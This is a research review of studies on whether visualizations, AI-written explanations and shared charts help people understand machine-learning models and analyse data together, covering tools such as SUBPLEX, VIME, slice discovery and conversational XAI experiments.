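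*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well different explanation methods reveal spurious signals that nobody knows about in advance, and its subtitle states that some methods "may be effective". A good score would mean that an explanation contains the necessary clue, but not that a person would notice it. The participants who explained away the spike at 38 are a reason to doubt that people would.

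People did better in Kaufman's study of an unfair loan model. Many noticed the bias, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the model was fair. Together with Adebayo's results, this suggests that charts help people much more when they already suspect a specific problem. But even after a warning, people with heatmaps or influential training images did not reject the faulty model.

### Finding the groups that a model fails on

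Nobody can inspect thousands of predictions one at a time, so some tools sort cases into groups for people to examine. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *SUBPLEX*, present a tool that groups cases by their explanations. For a model that accepts or rejects credit applications, a search works like this:

1. An explanation method such as LIME calculates feature attributions for every applicant.
2. The software groups applicants whose attributions are similar. One group might contain people whose results depended mainly on recent credit inquiries, and another might contain people whose results depended on late payments.
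3. A scatterplot shows each applicant as a dot, colored by group. Next to it, a table of bar charts shows how much each feature contributed on average in each group.
4. The user sorts the table to see which features mattered most in one group, or draws a line around some dots to compare those applicants with the rest.
5. The user merges similar groups or turns the selected dots into a new one.
6. The user sends the group back to the programming notebook to examine the original records or run further tests.

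In one of the paper's examples, an expert added random numbers to the credit data as extra features and retrained the model. The random features contributed little in groups where the model had a clear basis for its decisions, and more in groups where no real feature stood out. The expert merged the latter groups and concluded that noise was more likely to affect the model's decisions about unusual applicants. This search succeeded, but the expert had planted the fault and knew which bars to check.

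SUBPLEX groups applicants by the reasons for the model's predictions about them, not by whether the predictions are right. A strange-looking group might contain no more errors than any other, so the user still has to compare the predictions with what happened. The scatterplot can also make groups look more distinct than they are, because the software pulls members of the same group closer together.

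Chan and colleagues evaluated the tool in one-hour interviews with five data scientists. Some became suspicious when features that should have been meaningless made large contributions. Several didn't understand what a dot's position meant. The interviews did not measure whether the tool helped anyone find more faults.

Another tool, VIME (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), is for models that make a series of predictions over time. It shows the predictions as a Sankey diagram, in which bands trace how cases move from one value to another. For a model of driving behavior, the bands might connect cars' speeds entering an intersection to their speeds leaving it. Users can filter the diagram to one scenario and compare the model's predictions with the training data.

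Fourteen graduate students with machine-learning experience compared VIME with Google's What-If Tool, which the researchers had adapted to handle series of predictions. Six students examined the driving model, and eight examined a model that forecast the physical functioning of people with multiple sclerosis. Each student first used both tools to recreate an assigned scenario, such as drivers stopping as they leave an intersection. They then picked one tool to explore their own scenarios. Twelve picked VIME, and one of the other two later switched to it.

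VIME's users found several faults. The driving model predicted that cars could enter an intersection at over 50 miles per hour and come to a full stop before leaving it, which is physically impossible. It also had no information about the color of traffic lights, so it couldn't distinguish stopping at a red light from stopping at a green one. Students found groups of cases easier to examine in VIME, but could reach a single case faster in the What-If Tool.

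This evaluation gives no measured evidence that the tools help people find a model's capabilities or limits. Das Antar and colleagues did not count errors or collect usability ratings. Most students also used only one of the tools when exploring freely, so the faults they found can't be used to compare the tools fairly.

The students could recognize an impossible stop from everyday experience, but they had no medical training to help them judge the multiple sclerosis model. Some assumed that the training data must be right. In an example from the paper, the model predicted that some people who woke up very tired would still function well at the end of the day. None of the 15 matching records showed this, but it does happen, because some people can stay active despite fatigue. A mismatch between a model and its data may therefore be an error, but the user needs knowledge of the subject to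 tell.

### Checking whether a suspected weakness is real

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) went further than these evaluations by checking whether people's conclusions were correct. It studied slice discovery, in which software looks for groups of similar cases, called slices, where the model makes many errors. A person then describes what the cases in each slice have in common.

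Fifteen computer-science students examined slices, which were grids of 20 photographs with an object-detection model's errors marked. Some slices came from two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors, included for comparison. The students wrote a hypothesis about each slice, for example, that the model often missed broccoli on pizza.

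The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of slices | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
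| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's slices led students to write significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did. Students found slices from both programs easier to describe than random errors, but hypotheses about easily described slices were not more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two programs.

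A convincing slice can mislead an analyst. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80% of all applicants, and a program presents a slice of 20 applicants, 15 of whom are self-employed people the model got wrong. The analyst concludes that the model does badly on the self-employed. But the test data contains 100 self-employed applicants, and the model is right about 80 of them, the same rate as for everyone else. The analyst was misled because the program showed 15 of the model's 20 errors on self-employed applicants and left out the 80 it got right.

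The three students who looked at a slice all gave the same description of it in only 25% of cases, and each gave a different description in 30%. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people test a hypothesis immediately and that search for examples both for and against it. In the bank's case, counting all the self-employed applicants would have been enough to test the hypothesis.

### Checking language models

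Readers can check a mathematical solution step by step, which they can't do with a loan prediction. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested whether better displays help people follow a language model's solutions and find errors in them. The researchers turned the model's written reasoning into three interactive formats, including a graph. Across 125 participants, the interactive formats significantly improved performance, and participants preferred the graph. Felder and colleagues found no such gain in people's judgments of answers, but they used easy problems.

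In other recent tools, a program searches for errors before a person looks at the display. ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), automatically flags possible errors in a model's reasoning and draws the connections between steps. Its evaluation included a test of the error-detection program, two case studies, and interviews with 16 people. Interviews can't establish whether people caught more errors than they would have by reading plain text. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a tool that collects recurring problems in a language model's answers. Its user questionnaire includes a section on whether people trust the tool and feel confident in their understanding of the model. Their answers may provide little evidence about the errors they find.

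A display can also reveal errors that people would miss if they read only the model's answers. *Spatial Action Review* (Mohinta and Cardona, 2026) examines a model that answers questions about electron-microscope images and marks points for other software to act on. Among 541 image regions, the points failed a dashboard's check in 54.4% of the cases where the written answer was correct. Of all the records, 27.4% were silent failures, which a supervisor who read only the answer would not see. These figures don't measure how many of the failures a person would find with the dashboard.

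Errors are easiest to see when the right answer is next to the model's. *Lexara* (2026) presents a toolkit for testing language models that answer questions about data with charts. The toolkit shows the model's chart beside the correct reference chart. One participant said of a failure, "Seeing it next to the reference chart made that obvious." Another found a difference in the underlying code between two charts that looked identical. But someone has to prepare the right answers in advance, so this method can only find errors on questions the testers have thought to ask.

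## Does it help when an AI explains the visualization?

An AI-written explanation can make people trust a model more and feel that they understand its visualization better, but whether they actually understand it better depends on the kind of help. Open conversation with a language model did not improve understanding or decisions in two controlled studies, and in one of them it made people more likely to abandon correct answers. A system that corrects specific misreadings has done better. Most of this evidence is direct, because people examined explanations of a model. The research on shared understanding between people and AI is indirect and comes mainly from a puzzle task and interviews.

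### What the AI does and where errors can enter

An AI can take part in reading a chart in several ways. For the loan applicant with a score of 0.55, it could write in a caption that education contributed most to the score. It could answer a loan officer's questions, such as what the base value means. It could mark the part of the chart that supports or contradicts the officer's interpretation. It could also suggest where to look, as ReasonDiag does by flagging possible errors in a language model's reasoning.

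The AI that explains the chart is often separate from the model, so errors can enter at several points. At the bank, a random forest might produce the score and a language model might write the caption. The random forest can be wrong about the applicant. The chart can misrepresent the random forest, which is a risk when LIME and KernelSHAP give different values for the same model. The language model can misread the chart. So a caption that matches the chart may still describe a bad prediction.

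*ChartFI* (2026) tested how accurately multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, describe charts. The best model scored 0.95 for faithfulness to the chart, and an open model, Llama-4-Scout, scored 0.73. Models often misread bar heights or line positions when the chart had no number labels. A designer can avoid this problem by giving the model the numbers behind the chart.

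### Written explanations beside seven charts

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* is the main test of AI-written explanations for model visualizations. Its 128 online participants went through seven scenarios twice, once with only the chart and a short description of the scenario, and once with an added explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the two versions was random.

The charts covered most of the common types. Two showed SHAP contributions, one for a single patient's risk of death and one for many manufactured products. The others were a LIME chart of heart-attack risk, partial dependence plots for bike rentals, a ranking of features for credit risk, a biography with highlighted words, and a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. Each explanation described the model's task, the type of chart and how to read it. It then interpreted the specific example, gave an analogy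 and described the practical use.

After each scenario, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction. The effect size here is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes.

| Rating (1–5) | Chart alone | Chart with explanation | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 | 0.47 |
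| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 | 0.39 |

Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, by between 0.19 points for the highlighted biography and 0.53 points for the circuit board. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. In an earlier test with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o, the gains were similar, at 0.43 points in perceived understanding and 0.30 in trust.

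The researchers also used a mediation analysis to test whether trust rose because people felt they understood more. Each extra point of perceived understanding went with about 0.68 extra points of trust. Multiplying this by the 0.35-point gain in perceived understanding gives 0.24 points, nearly the whole rise in trust. The remaining 0.02 points were not statistically significant.

This pattern fits the idea that explanations raise trust by making people feel they understand. But it can't show that the feeling of understanding came before the trust, a limit it shares with Kaufman's analysis of perceived bias. Someone who simply liked the text might have rated both their understanding and their trust higher.

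The text may also have raised trust by adding favorable information. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include relevant accuracy improvements. In the explanation of the circuit-board heatmap, readers were told that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93%. That could reassure a reader without helping them understand the heatmap any better.

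Both outcomes are self-reports, so participants' actual understanding may not have improved. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the effect on their reliance is unknown.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how people used an AI's predictions when making decisions about census or student records. Participants followed the predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Highly persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the extreme versions unconvincing.

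*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of SHAP values on five tasks, such as judging how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, and they made unreliable predictions harder to spot. Language models stood in for human readers, so these results are only a reason to run the same tests with people.

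### Asking an AI about a model

A conversation could help more than a caption because people can ask about whatever confuses them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time.

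One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, partial dependence plots and a tool for testing what-if questions. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with preset options, and one of these chats also referred to the features the person had used in their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on the language model GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and described them.

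| Help with the prediction | Agreed with the model | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the model was right | Correct final decisions | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with set options | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat that used the person's own reasons | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
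| Language-model chat | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the model more, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the language-model chat were the least likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong. They did significantly worse on this measure than people with the dashboard, even though they spent nearly twice as long on the study.

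They also did worst on the measure of objective understanding. It compared the three features people said had most influenced their own decisions with SHAP's ranking for the model. The measure is imperfect because someone could understand which features the model used and still base a decision on others. The abstract reports that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the statistical tests did not support this for any of the chats.

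He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing an explanation. In their data, people who felt they understood more also tended to overrely more on the AI. The size of the harm is uncertain, since a model that is right 70% of the time makes only about three errors in ten cases. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up to their registered plan.

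In a smaller experiment, conversation did no measurable harm but didn't help. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a deliberately weakened model that made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of each feature's contribution and practiced on 16 cases with feedback. During practice, one group could ask a language model about the charts, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers.

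Participants then worked without either form of help. Those who had used the chat answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for those who had used the fixed list. They identified 34% of the regions where the model performed badly, compared with 31%. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in the accuracy of their bike predictions.

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but the experiment can't show whether this was due to the charts, the feedback or common sense about cycling. Kruschel and colleagues report that participants made only modest use of the available help. The researchers expect a larger sample to give much the same result, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

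A conversational format can help even without a language model. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, gave one group a written report explaining a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Another group got the same kinds of explanations by choosing questions from a list in a chat window. Everyone then predicted the model's output for the same cases they had judged before seeing any explanations. The chat group did significantly better, but its members did not feel that they understood more.

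The people who improved most asked more questions about how changing a single feature would affect the prediction. But both those who improved a lot and those who improved a little rated the answers to these questions as the least useful.

The result warrants some caution because Mindlin and colleagues analyzed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with a feature that had no effect on the model. This was meant to check attention, but it may also have removed people who had misunderstood the explanations.

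Free conversation worked well when the explainers were people. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, human experts played the part of the computer system and answered participants' questions. Participants then had to choose the best of three image-recognition models. All three made the same predictions on the examples but for different reasons, so participants had to understand the explanations to tell the models apart. The conversations significantly improved their choices and also increased trust. Because the experts were human, these results don't show that an AI could hold equally helpful conversations.

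### Why a fluent answer may not be enough

Common ground is what people in a conversation know they both understand. They build it by checking that the other person has followed, and they repair misunderstandings by clarifying or correcting what they said. This account comes largely from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who studied conversation between people.

Suppose a loan officer asks an AI why the bar for education is so long. The AI replies, correctly, that education contributed +0.20 to the score, more than any other feature. The officer concludes that more schooling makes people repay their loans. The AI's answer is clear, but the officer and the AI understand the bar differently, and nothing in the conversation has revealed this. A human expert might have asked the officer what the number meant and then corrected the mistake.

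In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied whether people and an AI build common ground while solving puzzles. The evidence is indirect, since the puzzles involved no model visualization. In each pair, a helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to pick those pieces out of 24 and arrange them by following the helper's messages. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half as the helper and half as the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

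Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the worker's progress, because mistakes were visible on the board. Studies of human pairs had found that people who can't see the same thing make up for it by asking and clarifying more. In this study, pairs without a shared view clarified and corrected less, and mostly accepted each other's messages and moved on.

GPT-4.1's replies were fluent but often failed to repair misunderstandings. When one worker asked "is that right?", the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to another piece. In another pair, a person told the AI to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted to the AI, for example by using its identification numbers for the pieces, while the AI kept repeating long descriptions. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1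 and that other models may behave differently.

Professionals describe similar problems. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who worked on systems based on language models. They conclude that a long exchange can look like collaboration while the user does nearly all the work of finding and fixing misunderstandings. The practitioners' remedies included narrowing the task, asking the AI to restate what it had understood, and giving users clear ways to correct it.

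*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) found that language models told to check whether a person was following did so, and offered support, to some extent. But they did this inconsistently and did not adjust well to the individual.

A misunderstanding about a chart is harder to notice than one in the puzzle, where the helper can see a piece in the wrong place. When a loan officer misreads a bar, the chart looks the same, so an AI can correct the mistake only if the officer says or does something that reveals it.

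### Checking what the reader thinks the chart shows

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which people write down their interpretation of a chart and then get help checking it against the chart. In one example, a user studied a scatterplot from a model that predicted how far patients' diabetes would progress. Each dot showed a patient's blood pressure and its SHAP contribution to the prediction. The user wrote, "Blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients."

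The language model GPT-4o first classifies such a statement as reading off a value, relating a feature's values to its contributions, or comparing contributions. It then fills in a template for that type, and the system turns the template back into a sentence. Menus and empty fields mark anything vague or missing so the user can complete it. In this case, the sentence became a claim that more patients had a positive contribution from blood pressure than a negative one.

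The system then highlights the relevant parts of the original chart and fades the rest. If another chart would suit the claim better, it adds one. Here it drew the positive and negative contributions as two clusters of dots, and their sizes showed the claim was wrong. In another example, a scatterplot supported a user's claim that the contributions of two features were unrelated.

The user, not the language model, judges whether the chart supports the claim. But the rewritten claim may differ from what the user meant. The user's statement about blood pressure could be about the disease, while the rewritten claim is only about the model's predictions. In that case, a chart that confirmed the rewritten claim would not confirm the user's statement.

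Twenty-five people tried the prototype online, and 84% called the added visual help "very helpful". When people had made a wrong statement and missed the error on the original chart, they spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the new display. That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so people might have caught some of these errors by looking at the original chart again.

Nuthalapati and colleagues also interviewed three people as they used the tool. All three thought it encouraged careful thinking, and one said typing an interpretation prompted critical thought about the data. But the tool sometimes added a chart whose connection to the statement was unclear, and the participants thought users would need some knowledge of charts and explanation methods.

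An AI can also link its statements to the evidence for them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that cited the analysis behind its claims about ordinary data. People rated claims as more accurate when they had citations, and said they understood the system better. These ratings don't show whether the citations helped anyone catch a false claim.

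The strongest evidence for correcting misreadings comes from *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested people's objective understanding. Its conversational system addresses the mistake Xuan and Collaris found in their experiments, drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. The experiment covered feature attributions and what-if curves for a single case, and compared the system with a baseline and with a simpler conversational system that described the explanation's scope.

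Both systems improved comprehension, but guidance aimed at people's misreadings worked better than information about scope, by 14.5 percentage points for one type of explanation and 22.7 for the other. Targeting misreadings may be why this guidance succeeded where the open chat in He's experiment did not. In an open chat, a loan officer who mistakes a SHAP bar for the effect of working longer hours has no reason to ask about it.

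## Does a shared visualization help people analyze data together?

A shared visualization can help people analyze data together, especially when everyone can control it. But two people sharing a chart do not always do better than one person, and there is little evidence that they do better than two people who work separately and then combine their results.

This evidence is all indirect, because people in these experiments analyzed survey data, house listings or fictional crimes, not a machine-learning model. But the experiments isolate the effect of sharing better than most studies of models do, because the researchers gave people the same problem and varied who worked together, who held which information, or who could see and control the chart.

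### One person or two

In *Do Four Eyes See Better than Two?*, Mark, Kobsa and Gonzalez (2002) had 100 students explore tables of data with one of two programs. Some students worked alone. Others worked with a stranger, either side by side at a large touch-sensitive whiteboard or in separate rooms, where they shared one program over a network and talked by speakerphone. In the first task, they had 30 minutes to answer ten questions about data from a dating service, such as whether men cheated on their partners more than women did.

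One program, InfoZoom, fits a whole table onto the screen, and users narrow it down by double-clicking a value. The other, Spotfire, offers familiar charts such as scatterplots and bar charts, but users must choose a chart and its variables from menus before they see anything useful. The researchers call InfoZoom the more transparent program because users can easily see what the data contains and what they can do with it. They expected pairs to gain less from Spotfire, since partners would have to agree on a plan before each chart.

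| Correct answers (of 10) | InfoZoom | Spotfire |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Remote pairs | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Pairs at the whiteboard | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| All pairs | 8.2 | 7.0 |

With InfoZoom, pairs answered significantly more questions correctly than individuals did. With Spotfire, the difference was small and not significant. This is only weak evidence that working together helps only with a transparent program, because Mark and colleagues found no significant effect when they tested directly whether the benefit of working together depended on the program. However, they had only about ten individuals or ten pairs in each condition, so they could easily have missed an effect.

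In the second task, students had 40 minutes to report anything they discovered in a population survey. This time, the benefit of working in pairs depended on the program. With InfoZoom, 87% of the pairs' findings were correct, compared with 75% for individuals. With Spotfire, pairs were correct 80% of the time and individuals 84%. Mark and colleagues suggest that partners catch each other's mistakes, and that mistakes are easier to see in a transparent display. But individuals using Spotfire were nearly as accurate as pairs using InfoZoom, so the second person may mainly have offset errors that InfoZoom made more likely.

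Pairs did not report significantly more findings than individuals, and their findings were no more meaningful. The researchers considered a finding meaningful if it compared things or was surprising. For example, "Union members earn more than other workers" counted as meaningful, but the average age of one narrow group of construction workers did not.

### What two people could have found separately

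A pair puts in twice as many hours as one person, so outperforming one person is weak evidence that working together helps. The 2002 experiment did not measure process loss, because nobody pooled the results of people who had worked separately, but its scores can illustrate the calculation.

Suppose each person has a 0.68 chance of finding the answer to any question, which matches the score of individuals with InfoZoom. Each person then has a 0.32 chance of missing it. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

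1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90

The real pairs answered 82% of the questions correctly, a process loss of 8 percentage points from this benchmark. For Spotfire, the same calculation gives a benchmark of 89%, but the real pairs scored 70%.

These benchmarks are too high if some questions were harder than others. A second person can help only with questions the first one missed, and those are mostly hard ones that the second person is also likely to miss. Suppose each person has a 0.96 chance of correctly answering each of five easy questions and a 0.40 chance on each of five hard ones. Each person's average is still 0.68. For a pair, the chance rises from 0.96 to nearly 1 on the easy questions and from 0.40 to 0.64 on the hard ones. The pair's average is therefore 0.82, which is what the real pairs scored.

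With this mix of questions, the process loss for InfoZoom disappears. A similar mix for Spotfire would lower the benchmark to about 0.81, still well above 0.70. This fits the researchers' idea that planning each chart together uses up the advantage of a second person, though they did not measure how long pairs spent planning.

The calculation also assumes that people can tell which answer is right when theirs differ. Mark and colleagues think this was fairly easy in the first task, because anyone could recognize the answer once the right view of the data was on the screen. They attribute the pairs' advantage to the greater chance that one of two people would find that view. If so, the students could have gained as much by working separately and comparing answers at the end.

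The results of the second task were similar. With InfoZoom, an individual reported about 14 findings, of which roughly 11 were correct, while a pair reported about 17, of which roughly 15 were correct. Two people working separately would have produced about 21 correct findings in total, which is more than the pair unless six or more overlapped. Mark and colleagues raise the related possibility that one person could look for findings and another could check them afterward, which might be as accurate and cost less.

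### Who controls the chart and who holds the evidence

Some problems are harder to divide. If two detectives each investigate a murder near a hospital, neither can see the pattern until they combine what they know. Balakrishnan, Fussell and Kiesler (2008), in *Do visualizations improve synchronous remote collaboration?*, studied remote pairs who had to identify a serial killer. Each partner had part of the evidence, and they discussed it by instant messaging.

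One group of pairs had only a spreadsheet. The other three had network diagrams, which draw lines between connected items, such as people who know each other. In one, each partner had a private diagram. In another, partners had view-only access to shared diagrams. In the last, both partners could fully control a shared diagram of all the evidence.

Pairs did better with any kind of diagram than with the spreadsheet alone. They did best when both could control the shared diagram, which also led them to use it more and discuss the case more. View-only access hurt performance somewhat and made communication even more important for finding the killer. This is plausibly because people who can't rearrange a diagram have to put each idea into a message instead of trying it out.

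The fully shared diagram also combined both partners' evidence, so some of its benefit may have come from the combined data rather than the shared display. In the grant proposal *Scaling Collaboration over Data and People*, Kiesler, Fussell and colleagues report that a diagram merging both partners' data raised the share of pairs who solved the case from 25% to 67%. These figures probably come from the 2008 experiment, but the researchers don't name the study or give the number of pairs. In a small sample, even a difference this large could be due to chance. With 12 pairs in each group, for instance, the figures would mean that 3 pairs solved the case in one group and 8 in the other, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

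In the same proposal, Kiesler and colleagues report that diagrams helped both individuals and pairs across their experiments, but pairs did no better than individuals who had the same data and similar tools. In many cases pairs did worse, and they took longer. The researchers describe this as a process loss caused by the effort of coordinating.

The 2008 experiment compared pairs with other pairs, so it shows that a better diagram helps a pair but not whether a pair does better than one person. Badam, Zeng and colleagues still cite it in *Supporting Team-First Visual Analytics through Group Activity Representations* to support the view that involving several analysts generally improves results.

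The difference between the dating questions and the murder case may explain why pairs beat individuals in only one set of experiments. One student could find the answer to a dating question and show it to the other. To identify the killer, partners had to connect many clues, and each had to explain why a clue mattered before the other could use it. The experiments also differed in their tools and how partners communicated, so this is a conjecture.

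In *Pitfalls of information access with visualizations in remote collaborative analysis*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2010) used the same kind of problem to test whether giving both partners all of the evidence makes the work easier than dividing it between them. In some pairs, each partner had half of the evidence, and in others, each had all of it. Each pair had a spreadsheet alone, private diagrams or a shared diagram.

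Diagrams again worked better than the spreadsheet, but how much better depended on how much evidence each partner held. When both partners had diagrams and all the evidence, they discussed the case less and considered fewer hypotheses. They also kept to wrong hypotheses for longer and showed more signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favored idea and neglect evidence against it.

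Partners have to ask each other questions when each holds only half of the evidence. With all of it, each can build a complete case alone, so they have less reason to talk and fewer chances to hear an objection. Too much information may also have contributed, because each partner had twice as much to read. Either way, giving people full access to a shared chart and the data behind it does not ensure that they will question each other's conclusions.

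### Knowing what a partner is doing

Partners work together more easily when they have what researchers call group awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what others are doing in a shared workspace. People in the same room get much of it by watching where others look and point. Remote partners need the software to supply it, for example by showing which data each person has selected.

Badam and colleagues compared two ways of showing partners which data the other is exploring. In their experiment, students worked in ten pairs to choose a house. Each partner had different requirements, such as a price under $200,000 or a school within two miles, and a researcher added one more requirement. Partners could talk but could not see each other's screens. In one version, a separate panel showed which parts of the data each person was exploring. The other version had the same panel and also marked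 each person's selections with a colored shadow on the charts.

Pairs took an average of 139 seconds per task with the shadows and 207 seconds without them. They also found the shadows easier to use, but did not make better choices with them. When at least one house met all the requirements, every pair chose a suitable one with either version. When none did, the partners had to compromise. In one of these tasks, where both partners knew all the requirements from the start, pairs chose houses further from the requirements with the shadows than without them.

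The researchers explain that the shadows were irrelevant in that task because each partner already knew what the other wanted. This explains why the shadows did not help, but not why the choices were worse. Both versions also provided some awareness of the partner's activity, so the experiment can't measure how much awareness helps compared with having none.

People can see which data a partner has selected without knowing what the partner has concluded from it. During a series of murders in Canada, the Vancouver police suspected a serial killer but did not tell the national police force they were working with. Goyal, Leshed and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Implicit Sharing in Collaborative Analysis*, tested a tool that could prevent such failures by sharing people's notes automatically.

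In one experiment, 34 pairs of students had an hour to find a serial killer, using materials adapted from Balakrishnan's experiments. Each student had 13 documents, seven of which their partner did not have. All the students could write digital sticky notes about the evidence and talk in a chat window. In half of the pairs, each person's notes also appeared immediately on their partner's screen.

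People with shared notes remembered more of the relevant clues and found the tool more useful. They did not report a heavier mental workload or exchange less information in the chat. In the 2010 experiment, by contrast, partners who both had all the evidence talked less. With shared notes, people can see what their partner is thinking but not everything the partner has read, so they still have a reason to ask questions. No experiment here compared the two kinds of sharing directly, and remembering clues is only a step toward identifying the killer.

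Sharing ideas early can also lead a pair to settle on one suspect too soon. In *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis*, Goyal and Fussell (2016) tested a display that showed pairs which suspects they had discussed. It helped them find clues and name the killer, but they rated it as less valuable than the standard display. Such a display may be useful partly because it interrupts people to remind them of suspects they have neglected, which they may not enjoy. Szymanski's comparison of charts and text also found that people did not prefer the version that worked better.

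### Handing over an unfinished analysis

Partners do not always work at the same time. One analyst may finish a shift and hand the work to another, who has to find out what the first one learned, what they suspected and what they had not yet checked. The final chart rarely shows all of this.

In *Supporting Handoff in Asynchronous Collaborative Sensemaking Using Knowledge-Transfer Graphs* (2018), Zhao, Glueck and colleagues built a tool in which analysts draw a diagram of people, places and events as they read documents. They can attach comments and links to the sources. A timeline lets the next analyst replay how the diagram developed, and tags mark items as, for example, important, uncertain or still to do.

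In the main experiment, 20 people each took over the same unfinished investigation of suspicious events in a small town. Only 11 of the 246 documents contained useful clues, and the diagram participants inherited covered two of those 11. Half of the participants had the timeline and tags, while the rest had a version without either.

| | With timeline and tags | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and leads understood from the inherited diagram (of 9) | 6.4 | 4.5 |
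| Score for explaining the case at the end (of 11) | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| New key documents added to the diagram (of 9) | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The differences in the first two rows were significant. Both groups spent just under seven minutes studying the inherited diagram, so those with the timeline and tags learned more in the same time. Nine of the ten people with these features followed the investigation from its beginning, compared with one of the ten without them. The others often jumped between items that looked interesting or started from the densest parts of the diagram. The experiment can't separate the effect of the timeline from that of the tags, because participants had both or neither.

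The inherited diagram was also unusually good. The researchers had prepared it themselves, with 15 tags and comments that pointed in the right directions and no misleading information. But when another 18 people worked in relays of three, those who could use tags added an average of only 2.6 per session. Most participants became too absorbed in the case to write down their reasoning for the next person, although the researchers had asked them to. A timeline helps here because it records the work automatically.

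In these relays, people without the timeline and tags were more likely to double-check what their predecessors had found. Double-checking wastes time if the earlier findings are right, but it can catch mistakes. A tool that makes an inherited analysis easier to follow might also make people more likely to accept its errors. Zhao and colleagues could not test this in their main experiment because the inherited diagram contained nothing misleading. Such an effect would be a serious drawback in the arrangement Mark and colleagues suggest, where the second person's job is to check the first person's work.

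### What remains difficult at a distance

*Challenges in Synchronous & Remote Collaboration Around Visualization* (Brehmer, Itoh and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 problems that remain when people examine charts together remotely. The 29 researchers developed the list in a seminar and a series of later meetings, and they say it is not an exhaustive survey. The list reflects their informed judgment about what needs work and doesn't measure how much each problem harms a group's analysis.

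In ordinary video meetings, one person usually shares a screen and the others can only watch, much like the view-only pairs in the 2008 experiment. Newer web-based charts let everyone select and annotate data at the same time, but people may still have to follow the chart, the video and the chat in separate programs, which makes it harder to notice what others are doing.

It is less clear how much people lose by working remotely. Brehmer and colleagues consider the advantages of working face to face poorly defined, and Mark and colleagues found no significant difference between remote pairs and pairs at a whiteboard.

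Partners may also have unequal equipment and authority. One person may view a chart on a phone while another uses a large monitor or a virtual-reality headset, so they can't see the same detail or use the same controls. An analyst may know the data better than the manager who makes the final decision, and have to persuade the manager. The pairs in the crime and house experiments had equal roles, so these studies provide little evidence about whether a shared chart helps the analyst do that. They also can't show whether a display that works for two people would work for twenty.

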